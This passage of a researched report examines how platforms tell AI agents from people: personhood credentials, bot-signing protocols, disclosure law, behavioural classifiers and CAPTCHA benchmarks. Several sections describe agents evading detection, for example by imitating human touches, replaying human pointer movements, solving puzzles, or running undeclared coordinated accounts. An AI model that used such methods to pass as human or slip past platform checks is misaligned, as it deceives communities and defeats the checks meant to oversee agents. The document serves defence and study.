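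Unlike delegation, renting lets one operator collect many people's credentials. Paid workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each, and Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if a site lets people reuse a credential without limit. If the site limits reuse, each worker can open only one account there, whereas a CAPTCHA worker can solve thousands of puzzles. Once the site bans that account, the operator has to find another worker.

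How much this deters operators depends on what holders charge. In the earlier example, an account earned $0.10 a day, so renting a credential for a single payment of $5 would add 50 days to the time the operator needs to break even. Adler and colleagues argue that the price will be high because people will not want to give up their only credential. But someone who never visits a site that asks for a credential loses little by renting it out. The rulings in Kenya and the Philippines suggest that some people had their irises scanned mainly for the tokens. If so, some of them would probably also rent out their credentials for a modest sum.

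The main defence proposed against transfer is to make credentials expire or to check regularly that the original holder still has them. Such checks should work well against a thief, who can't produce the holder's face. A holder who rents out a credential can still pass them, so they discourage renting only by making it more expensive. Suppose an account earns 10 cents a day and the holder charges 10 cents for each face check. If the site requires a check every day, the holder's fee takes everything the account earns. If it requires one every 30 days, the fee takes about 3%. World's Zoom badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. Even a daily check does almost nothing to stop a holder from using an agent on their own account, because the holder is there to pass it.

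Expiry also causes a problem if renewal gives the holder a new key, because the holder's nullifiers then change too. Somebody who renews every month could return after each ban, or build up 12 accounts in a year unless the site closes accounts whose credentials have lapsed. An issuer can avoid this by checking the person again and keeping the same key, but that requires a link between the person and the key.

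The same tension arises when someone loses a phone. An issuer that keeps no link between people and keys protects their privacy well, but it can't tell which entry on its list to cancel. Refusing replacements would lock out honest users, but issuing them too readily would lead people to claim they had lost credentials they still have. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates that limit how long a thief can use a credential and how long the victim must wait for a new one. If credentials expire after 30 days, one stolen at a random time stays usable for 15 days on average. World added account recovery and key replacement in April 2026, according to *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026). Digital wallets bring further risks, and the web standards body W3C published a threat model for credentials of this type in January 2026 (*AI Identity*,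 2026).

### What several issuers do to the limit

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that each person can hold a few credentials but not an unlimited number. A single issuer for everyone would make the limit stricter, but they think it would have too much power. People who objected to its methods would have no alternative, and a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials.

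If a site accepts credentials from *k* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can open up to *k* × *a* accounts. The table shows how many people an operator must recruit to run 1,000 accounts if each recruit enrols with every issuer.

| What the site accepts | Accounts per person | People needed for 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer, one account | 1 | 1,000 |
| Three issuers, one account each | 3 | 334 |
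| Three issuers, three accounts each | 9 | 112 |
| Ten issuers, three accounts each | 30 | 34 |

Having a few issuers does little harm to a large vote. If 10,000 people vote and 1% of them use three credentials while everyone else uses one, that 1% casts 2.9% of the votes. In a small community, a voter who used three credentials could decide the result without renting any from other people.

The table also assumes that every issuer keeps to its limit. If one of the ten misses duplicates or sells extra credentials, an operator can get all 1,000 from it, however careful the other nine are. A site can stop accepting the bad issuer's credentials once it discovers the problem, but the system's privacy makes that harder because nullifiers don't show that 1,000 credentials belong to one person.

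Adler and colleagues offer two partial remedies. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could check privately whether somebody has already used that card with another issuer. Or a site could choose issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Cross-checking partly undermines people's choice of issuer, since a person may have picked one to avoid dealing with another. Separate territories preserve the limit better, but they leave each resident with a single issuer, which Adler and colleagues set out to prevent.

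### Whether a credential is only another signal

Supporters of graded scoring can accept all of this and still argue that a credential is one more piece of evidence, with its own error rate, rather than a replacement for a score. Suppose that 60% of people on a platform can show a credential and that 3% of agents can, because their operators have rented, stolen or lent one. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an account that started at even odds and shows a credential has a 95% chance of being human. If the credential opens the highest access tier, operators will pay to get more of them. Once 30% of agents have one, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to 67%.

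A missing credential is even weaker evidence. In the first case, its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.41, which leaves a 29% chance that the account is human. A platform that refused everyone without a credential would shut out 40% of its human users. Adler and colleagues expect a missing credential to become stronger evidence as adoption spreads, because trustworthy users will have a reason to show theirs. Well under 1% of people in North America now have a World ID, so not having one is almost no evidence about whether an account is human.

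Supporters of credentials can fairly argue that these limit how many accounts agents can run. Faking a signal such as typing rhythm costs little per extra account, so agents can show it as often as people do. A thousand credentials require a thousand people, or 334 if each person can get one from each of three issuers, and the last credential costs about as much to rent as the first. This limit, which no behavioural score can guarantee, holds even when a credential doesn't show who is at the keyboard. If all 5,000 members of a community let agents vote for them, the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that a credential is no evidence of a human voter, but the agents still cast only 5,000 votes.

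This answer is convincing for votes, sign-ups and anything else where the harm comes from the number of accounts. It is much less convincing for conversation, because readers want to know whether a person wrote a reply, and a cap on accounts doesn't help with that. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They write that a service that forbids its verified members to delegate to AI will need ways to detect AI-powered behaviour, such as activity at all hours of the day. But that is a behavioural signal, and if their first premise is right, agents will learn to imitate people's hours too.

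## The case against sorting accounts into human and machine

A third group of critics objects to both scoring and credentials because people now share their accounts with agents. This group thinks platforms should instead ask how an account behaves and who is responsible for it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the view: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Cloudflare sells tools for managing automated traffic, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but platforms do have to deal with the examples it gives: a program that books concert tickets for someone at night, a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader, and a company that routes its employees' traffic through a proxy. All three can look automated, and a site may have no reason to refuse any of them.

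### When a person and an agent share an account

A shopper may browse a store and then hand the checkout to an assistant. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe Precursor, a Cloudflare system that follows a visitor's behaviour throughout a session. It made 206 million assessments in 24 hours, and they report that sessions often passed from human to agent and back, but give no figure. A site also can't easily tell whether the account's owner agreed to the handoff. PPC Land points out that an agent logging in for its user looks to a server much like a thief taking over the account.

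Such agents are still a small part of web traffic. According to Fortune (2026), the firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year. But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, citing the same research, reports that these agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025.

In discussions, a person who pastes in AI-written text may be the more common case. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites estimates that AI generates as much as 40% of the content on LinkedIn and about 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia. Much of LinkedIn's share presumably comes from real people posting under their own names, who would pass any test of human presence. Some people use a model because they are writing in a second language or find typing difficult.

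The critics' argument is stronger for shops than for forums. A ticket seller makes the same sale whether a person or an assistant fills in the form. Someone who asks a forum what it is like to live with an illness wants answers from people who have lived with it, and even a polite, well-informed agent can't provide them. The critics therefore need alternatives to sorting that also work for conversation.

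### How an agent declares itself

Agents could instead identify themselves in a way that others can't forge. Reddit's labels for automated accounts do this within one site. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting, would do it across the web. It has been a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, since 1 September 2026 (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026).

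Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation and the draft itself, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe these steps:

1. The operator creates a private and a public key and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement. It names the site that the agent is contacting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
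3. The agent sends the statement and the signature along with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that it matches the signature.
5. If it does, the site can treat the key's address as the sender's name, and admit, limit or block that sender.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the statement, not who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. By default, the signature doesn't cover the text of a post, so anyone who captured a signed request could reuse the signature with different text on the same site until it expired. An agent can prevent this by also signing a digest, a short code computed from the text.

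An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. Friedman and Resnick's argument about easily replaced names therefore applies to declared agents too, and a site has reason to limit a new address's access until that address has a record.

In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents". Lee, in *The age of agents*, defines these as agents that are generally directed by an end user, run on a service that signs their requests, and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Signing doesn't make an agent look more human. Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests and always receives a bot score of 1 (almost certainly automated), and the site decides separately whether to admit it.

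The signature usually identifies the service, not the customer using it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page warns that a site may trust an agent service without trusting every user behind it. If a thousand forum accounts were run through such a service, the forum could not tell from the signatures alone whether they belonged to one customer or a thousand. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, which would help sites tell customers apart but reduce users' privacy.

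### Services that want agents but not scripts

A signature doesn't show that a language model is involved, since a simple script can use the key too. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a test for services that welcome agents but want to keep out scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. The test reverses the logic of a CAPTCHA, because it is meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a simple program.

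The service fills a story template with random names and values, then asks a question about the story. It computes the answer from those values, while the client has to work out the facts from about 800 words of prose. Eight models answered 96.5% of 100 such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. The weakest model scored 85%, and two scripts scored 21% and 4%. Xu and Li also trained classifiers to sort visits into humans, agents and simpler bots.

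A score of 21% is too high if a script can keep trying, because it would get through after about five attempts of about three milliseconds each. If the questions are independent, requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the script's chance of passing to about 1%. It would also cut the models' average chance to about 90%, and the weakest model's to 61%.

The test also doesn't stop a hostile agent. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, answering a question costs about 0.16 cents, far less than the 2 cents a post was worth in the earlier example. Xu and Li accept that a hostile operator may use a model, and note that a client could pass once with a model and then hand over to a script. If one pass covered 1,000 posts, the cost per post would be negligible. Proof-of-Agentness is useful for protecting servers from floods of junk, but it isn't meant to keep agents out of human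 discussion.

### Judging conduct

A platform can also hold everyone to the same rules of conduct, such as posting limits or a ban on unsolicited messages. Lee and Elmore distinguish the risk of a particular action from trust, which a visitor builds over time. Cloudflare, for example, requires the bots it lists as verified to identify themselves honestly, keep to a reasonable rate of requests and obey sites' instructions for crawlers, and it removes those that break the rules.

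To judge conduct over time, a site must recognise returning visitors, which conflicts with anonymity. According to Cloudflare, a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once. Today's web is largely decentralised and anonymous, so someone a site has blocked can return under a new name.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites admit agents and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. Since 2019, Cloudflare has accepted anonymous tokens showing that a visitor has, for example, solved a challenge. But a visitor who receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two can still use the other 98, because nobody can cancel them.

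### What community moderation costs

Communities can also set and enforce their own standards. Gilbert, who studies online communities, helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. The moderators remove every answer that isn't in-depth, whoever wrote it. Reddit's voting favours early answers, so without this rule a quick, poor answer would gain attention while an expert was still writing. The rule also removes shallow AI-written answers without anyone having to decide whether a machine wrote them.

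But AskHistorians also restricts the use of AI, so its moderators face the question the critics wanted to avoid. They used to spend their time judging expertise, and Gilbert writes that they now also have to judge whether a poster is human. They sometimes ban real people they have mistaken for bots, or wrongly accuse members of using AI. The forum allows some uses of AI and hears appeals, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation.

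Members also accuse one another more often than before. The forum does have AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says that members rarely accuse those accounts. They often accuse real experts, and in one case accused a famous historian with a long record on the forum. Accusations fall disproportionately on people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities. The moderators remove public accusations, which adds to work that Gilbert describes as "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun".

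This is one moderator's account of an unusually strict forum, and it doesn't include error rates or hours worked. It does suggest that under local rules, people still have to be sorted from agents, and the work shifts to volunteers. Gilbert cites volunteer moderators' work as one reason Reddit and Wikipedia contain less AI-written material than LinkedIn. That is plausible, but the sites differ in many other ways.

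### What the law requires

An operator who wants to deceive people will not choose to sign requests or display a label. Laws in California and the European Union require disclosure in some cases.

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Menaldo's *I Am Robot* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, if the purpose is to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law doesn't cover an undeclared agent that joins a discussion for any other purpose. It also doesn't cover an account that a person and an agent share equally, because it applies only to accounts whose activity is all or substantially all automated, according to LegiList's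 *AB 410* (2025). AB 410, a bill to amend the law, passed the state Assembly 77 to 2 in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

The EU's rules are broader. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain, without binding force, who has to do what:

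| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system so that people know they are interacting with AI | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | The provider | Help with standard editing, and changes that don't substantially alter the user's input |
| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The deployer, which uses the system | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

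According to the law firm William Fry, the first duty matters most for agents in discussions, and the guidelines give bots on social networks as an example. The draft guidelines went further than the Act's text, as Conventus Law describes them. If a provider couldn't reliably tell whether an agent would interact with a person, the agent had to disclose what it was wherever an interaction was reasonably foreseeable.

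The marking duty started later for systems already on the market, on 2 December 2026, and a related requirement that different watermark detectors work together will apply from 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer, so the third duty doesn't cover an ordinary member who pastes AI-written text into a forum. A platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks on AI-generated content, but Article 50 doesn't require them to look for undeclared agents. Authorities can punish a hostile operator only after somebody finds the agents and connects them to the operator.

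### A thousand polite accounts

Even if most honest bot operators sign their requests, a missing signature will be weak evidence of whether a visitor is human, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. Rules of conduct may not help, since one operator can make a fringe opinion look popular by running a thousand accounts that each follow the rules and are courteous, on topic and only occasionally active.

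Supporters of judging accounts by their conduct reply that platforms can look for coordination. Accounts that support one another have to appear in the same places, share links or repeat a message, and a platform can detect these patterns without deciding whether a person or an agent is typing.

How well this works depends on how many accounts the operator has. Suppose a forum has 10,000 threads a month and an operator wants five supportive replies in each of 1,000 threads. With 50 accounts, chosen at random for each thread, every account posts in about 100 threads and any two of them share about eight. Two unrelated members who each post in 100 random threads would share about one. A single pair that shares eight threads is weak evidence, because a forum with 100,000 members has about 5 billion pairs and some will share that many by chance. Fifty accounts are much more suspicious if every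 pair of them repeatedly shares threads.

With 1,000 accounts, however, each posts in only about five threads, and about 98% of pairs never post in the same one. The platform then has to look for other things the accounts share, such as wording, links, devices or payment details, and language models can easily vary the wording. Real communities also produce false alarms. People who love Roman history post in the same threads every week, and members of a campaign group may post the same link on the same day.

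Some of the best recent evidence that platforms can find coordination comes from Reddit, which uses language models to find coordinated accounts and revokes inauthentic votes. But this evidence doesn't show how many coordinated accounts go undetected, and the fall in users' exposure to spam reflects all of Reddit's measures together.

The example also shows why judging conduct can't fully replace the other two approaches. An operator limited to 50 accounts has to reuse them often enough for a pattern to appear, while one who can cheaply open 1,000 does not. Detecting coordination therefore works best on a platform that also makes extra accounts expensive or limits how many each person can have.

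## Whether devices, behaviour and puzzles still tell agents from people

In laboratory tests during 2026, simple classifiers could still tell AI agents from people almost perfectly by how they typed, scrolled and moved the pointer. But few of those agents were trying to pass as people, and much of the difference came from the software that connects a model to a browser, which an operator can change without changing the model. Puzzles have been less reliable than behaviour for telling agents from people. Supporters of credentials expect agents to become indistinguishable from people online.

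### What a site can read

Every request to a website comes from a network address, which shows roughly where the connection originates and whether it belongs to a data centre, a home or a mobile network. A script on the page can read the browser's type, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, and combine them into a device fingerprint. It can also record the time of every key press, scroll and pointer movement.

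| Evidence | What it can indicate | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Whether the connection comes from a data centre or a home | Who or what is using the connection |
| Device fingerprint | Whether the machine is unusual, and whether many accounts share it | Whether a person is operating an ordinary machine |
| Device attestation | Whether the hardware and software are genuine | Whether a person is operating the device |
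| Typing, scrolling and pointer movement | Whether the input looks like the work of human hands | Who composed the text, or who will use the account tomorrow |

A home IP address is weak evidence of a person now that some agents run on their users' own computers. A browser fingerprint is also weak evidence, because an agent working in someone's usual browser has that browser's fonts and screen size. Fingerprints are more useful against an operator who runs many accounts on identical rented machines.

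Device attestation is harder to fake. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a private key in a secure chip and vouches for the matching public key. A site sends the device a random number, the chip signs the number together with a statement about the hardware and software, and the site checks the signature. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old signature. An imitation phone running on a server has no such key, so it fails. An agent on a genuine phone or laptop passes, unless the statement also rules out any software that could control the device. Attestation is therefore better evidence of how many devices an operator has than of whether a person is using one, and it can help with counting only if the site can recognise a returning device.

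Behavioural signals are the only ones in the table that depend on who or what is operating the device at the time. Even they don't establish who or what wrote the text, because a person can read an agent's reply on one screen and type it out on another with human typing patterns.

### Seven agents on a test website

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to compare device fingerprints with behaviour. They tested seven agents that operate a browser: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and finding a forum thread and writing a long reply. On their own computers, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks in 546 sessions. Every visitor had a separate copy of the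 pages, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each session.

They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It sorted each session into one of eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "agent", precision is the share of sessions with that label that came from agents, and recall is the share of agents' sessions that got the label.

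F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high. A detector that labels every visitor an agent has perfect recall, but its precision is poor if many visitors are people.

Averaged over the eight classes, F1 was 0.82 with 418 browser features, 0.999 with 50 behavioural features and 1.000 with both. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but the gaps between keystrokes averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds and were far shorter and more regular than the students'. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to each target instead of moving continuously across the page, as the students' pointers did.

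The 0.82 figure mostly reflects confusion among Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. It is not the rate at which fingerprints separate agents from people. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people could well share fingerprints in practice. If a student had installed Claude for Chrome, the agent would presumably have had the student's fingerprint.

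F1 also depends on the share of visitors that are agents. The detector described earlier, which caught 95% of agents and wrongly flagged 2% of people, has an F1 for agents of 0.48 when 1% of accounts are agents, 0.82 when 5% are, and 0.94 when 20% are. In the FP-Agent experiment, about 93% of the sessions came from agents. Few forums have a share that high, so the score would probably be lower on a live site even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

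The researchers also tried training on two of the tasks and testing on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Part of that fall came from confusing one agent with another, which matters little to a platform that wants to exclude all agents. Adding the browser features brought F1 back to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the same computers appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may have improved partly by recognising them, which would not help on a real forum, where agents would run on computers absent from the training data.

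Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. The classifier stopped improving after about three minutes of behaviour, or about one minute when it also used the browser features. Someone who votes or writes a one-line comment may be gone by then, although a site can delay a post while it collects more evidence.

Wang and colleagues then turned on two free Cloudflare controls meant to block AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks, and only Manus was stopped. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably blocked the one agent that had identified itself. This is a poor result for sites that rely on the free controls to stop undeclared agents. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid detection, and the comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on sessions from the same seven agents.

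### The trace of automation software

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) investigated where the behavioural difference comes from. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation program. They trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots, with no agents in the training data, and tested them on the agents' sessions.

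Three of the four detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agents' sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third class and trained models on agents' sessions, three kinds of model identified every agent in all 30 runs.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original failure to having only two classes, because a detector that can only choose between people and bots has no category for agents. That explanation seems incomplete. One two-class detector caught every agent, and the researchers note that a detector trained with agents labelled as bots would have classified them as bots. The new training examples may have mattered as much as the new label. A platform that only wants to keep agents out needs recordings of agents to train its detector, but may not need a third class.

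Two features were enough to catch every agent: how often the browser reported pointer movement, and how much the length of clicks varied. The researchers had also built four measures of rhythm, expecting an agent's reasoning to show up as a pause followed by a burst of actions, but the detector didn't need them. Playwright sends commands to the browser and doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a hand on a mouse does. The detectors were recognising Playwright, and a simple script that used it would presumably leave much the same trace.

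With one feature alone, the detector labelled every session an agent, so it also caught every agent. Its precision was only 0.33 because agents were one of three equally sized classes.

The researchers next made the agents imitate people in four increasingly thorough ways. The most thorough replayed pointer movements that real people had made. The detectors still caught every session, because Playwright left its trace no matter how human the pointer's movements were. This is strong evidence that copying human movements doesn't hide Playwright, but the researchers didn't try this with other programs.

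The human data are a weaker part of the study. They came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, who never typed or scrolled, while the agents did ten varied web tasks. Removing the features most closely tied to the task did not change how well the detectors caught agents. But different systems recorded the people and the agents, and removing features can't fully rule out that the detectors relied on differences between those systems.

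### Agents that use ordinary input

An agent can also operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input through the operating system. Choudhary and colleagues expect such agents to escape their detector and note that some commercial agents can already work this way. A site then can't identify these agents by missing pointer events and has to judge whether the movements and timing look human.

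*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that harder problem. The study tested six agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that read screenshots, move the pointer and press individual keys. These ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent made 30 visits to a test site, and 30 people did the same tasks there. Behaviour alone separated the people from the agents, and the agents from one another, with an F1 of 1.000.

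Other evidence scored lower, with an F1 of 0.85 for the timing of requests, 0.79 for the headers a browser sends with each request, and 0.74 for how it sets up an encrypted connection. Headers and connection details were often not enough to tell the three companies' agents apart, but they worked well for identifying people.

Pointer movements and keystrokes were therefore not enough to make an agent look human. But these agents did not try to disguise themselves. The three companies' agents sent headers showing that their browsers had no visible window, which is unusual for a person. All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so differences in the network evidence may partly have come from the laptop. Kang and colleagues discuss what disguise would cost an operator but leave testing it to future work.

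Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, tested disguise on phones. They want agents to avoid detection because platforms such as WeChat have restricted accounts whose owners let an assistant operate their apps. They recorded touches from people of different ages and from several agents, across 21 apps. Agents that didn't imitate people were easy to detect. Some waited 5 to 10 seconds between actions and others 50 to 80 seconds, while most people's gaps were close to zero. Faster models would narrow that difference even without disguise.

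Agents defeated several checks that relied on a single signal by imitating people. In social media apps, the accuracy of a check on the time between actions fell from 88% to 53%, barely better than guessing. A classifier that combined 24 features of each swipe remained at least 94.5% accurate, and at least 97.7% accurate when the agents had to imitate people while carrying out a task. Imitating people could also make the agents worse at their tasks. In trip-planning apps, one combination of methods cut their success rate from 75% to 15%.

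Zhu and colleagues' figures support the claim that agents can get past simple checks by imitating people, but that a combination of signals still catches most agents. This is narrower than their conclusion that agents can imitate people well without losing performance.

Even 94.5% accuracy is too low for a platform to refuse accounts on this evidence alone. If a detector misclassified 5.5% of people and 5.5% of agents, and 5% of accounts were agents, more than half of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

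### Puzzles

CAPTCHAs are the most familiar step-up check, and agents have become much better at solving them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and people on 20 types of puzzle. The best agent solved 40.0%, and people solved 93.3%. Later that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. The best result was 56% on a fixed grid of pictures, 21% when new pictures replaced the ones the agent had clicked, and 2% when an object could spread over several squares. Roundtable works on bot detection, so it has an interest in showing the limits of puzzles.

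By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving an average of 90% of the puzzles in a new test. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models ten types of puzzle, such as moving a slider into place, restoring a scrambled picture and clicking icons in order. Claude Opus 4.6 read distorted text perfectly but scored only 55.5% on clicking icons in order.

For eight of the ten types, the researchers also ran a version that checked how the agent reached its answer. A correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks, drags and changes on the page were consistent with properly solving the puzzle.

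| Model | Ten types, answer only | Eight types, answer only | Same eight types, process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the most. On the slider puzzle it dropped from 98% to 10%, so the model could nearly always find the right position but seldom reached it in a way the check accepted. Other changes lowered its scores less. Clutter on the page cut its average over the ten puzzle types to 79%, and harder versions of five types cut it to 62%.

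Checking the process is promising because it gets more evidence from a puzzle that people are already solving. The amount of extra evidence depends on how many people pass, but the main results cover only the models. If 90% of people passed, a pass would be twice as likely from a person as from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If only 50% did, it would be 1.1 times as likely, and the check would be nearly useless. Developers could also train agents on the process, as they have on the puzzles.

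Such training had a large effect in a test from September. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made 50,000 puzzles using the 20 types from Open CaptchaWorld and kept 4,000 for testing. Three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model scored 11.4% before training and 71.7% afterwards. Before training, it often failed simply because it never pressed the submit button. People scored 94.1%, though only two took the test.

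*MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) is closer to what agents meet in practice, because it draws its 18 types of puzzle from 2,095 real websites and gives more weight to those that a visitor would meet more often. It also found that a small model with special training did better than a much larger general one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a platform can't judge its puzzles by how well the best-known commercial models solve them.

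In CaptchaArena, humans solved 94.1% of the puzzles and the best commercial model solved 69.2%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of being human. An account that started at even odds would have a 58% chance of being human after a pass. A failure is more informative, with a ratio of 5.9 ÷ 30.8, or about 0.19, and would lower the chance from even odds to 16%. But sites usually let people try again, which also helps agents. The small trained model solved 86% of the puzzles when it had five attempts at each.

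New puzzle designs can restore the gap between people and agents, at least for a while. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, released in February 2026, introduced 27 types of puzzle that require quick perception, memory and action. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0%. A person was therefore about 17 times as likely to pass as GPT-5.2. Designers have since tried puzzles based on moving images (*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, 2026) and spatial reasoning (*TuringSpace*, 2026).

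It is hard to predict from a single test how long a new design will last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the scores above probably understate what current agents can do. Sites also can't count on staying ahead by changing the pictures. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) tested a solver that used only ordinary system input. The solver reached 85.4% accuracy and recovered every time the pictures changed during a simulated year.

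A puzzle that is hard for a language model can also be easy for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a test by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences, in which the solver had to rotate part of a photograph until it matched the rest. A script built on decades-old techniques solved all ten puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven and took 67 seconds. Many agents can run other programs, so a designer who tests a puzzle only on language models may badly overestimate how well it works.

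hCaptcha (2026), which sells puzzles, argues that they remain effective partly because they slow attackers down and raise their costs. Puzzles can have these effects even when many agents pass them.

### From the laboratory to a live site

The perfect scores for behaviour rest on very few people. About 109 of the sessions in FP-Agent's test set were human, and the classifier that used both kinds of evidence got all of them right. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still classify all 109 correctly about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out the error rate in the earlier example, where 19,000 people were wrongly flagged. The evidence is weaker still because each student supplied several sessions. In Kang and colleagues' test of 30 people, a classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of people would have had about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

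Undergraduates are also an unusually uniform comparison group. A public site has visitors who type with one finger, use assistive technology or browse with privacy tools, and some of them will look more like agents than any student did.

Another difficulty is that most of these classifiers were trained on sessions from the agents they had to recognise. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 models was operating a browser, using the model's actions and their timing. F1 for individual models reached 96% when every model used the same software to connect to the browser. A classifier trained with one such program and tested with another did little better than chance.

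They also left one model at a time out of the training data to test whether the classifier could detect unfamiliar models. Its score was how often it ranked a session from the missing model as more unfamiliar than a session from a known one, where 50% is chance. It scored above 60% for most models, but below 50% for one model on three of the four sets of tasks. An unfamiliar agent could still look quite unlike a person, but this experiment didn't test that. The results suggest that a classifier learns how a particular model behaves in particular software, and that it will need frequent updates.

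Classifiers can also mistake simple bots for agents. In a test with 12 people, two of Xu and Li's classifiers labelled 46 and 47 simple-bot visits, respectively, as agent visits. This error hardly matters to a forum that refuses both, but it does matter to a service that wants to admit agents and keep simple bots out.

Defenders can adapt too, by retraining their classifiers. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between the agents' actions, their classifier got much worse, but it recovered most of its accuracy after they retrained it on delayed sessions. Retraining takes seconds once defenders have labelled sessions.

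Whether a platform can get those sessions depends on who built the agent. If a member lets Comet or Claude for Chrome post under their name, the platform can run the same product itself, record as many sessions as it likes and learn to recognise them. Behavioural evidence should work well here as long as the companies don't make their agents imitate people. A private agent that its operator has tested against detectors is much harder to detect. The platform has no labelled sessions from that agent until it identifies one by other means.

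## Whether account history and writing remain evidence of a person

A platform that can't recognise a private agent from a single session can still look at the account's history over months or years, including its age, how steadily it posts, how often other members reply and how many votes it has earned. A long record used to be good evidence of a person. An operator could open 10,000 accounts in an afternoon but had to wait for them to age, and in the meantime somebody had to write posts that other people would want to answer.

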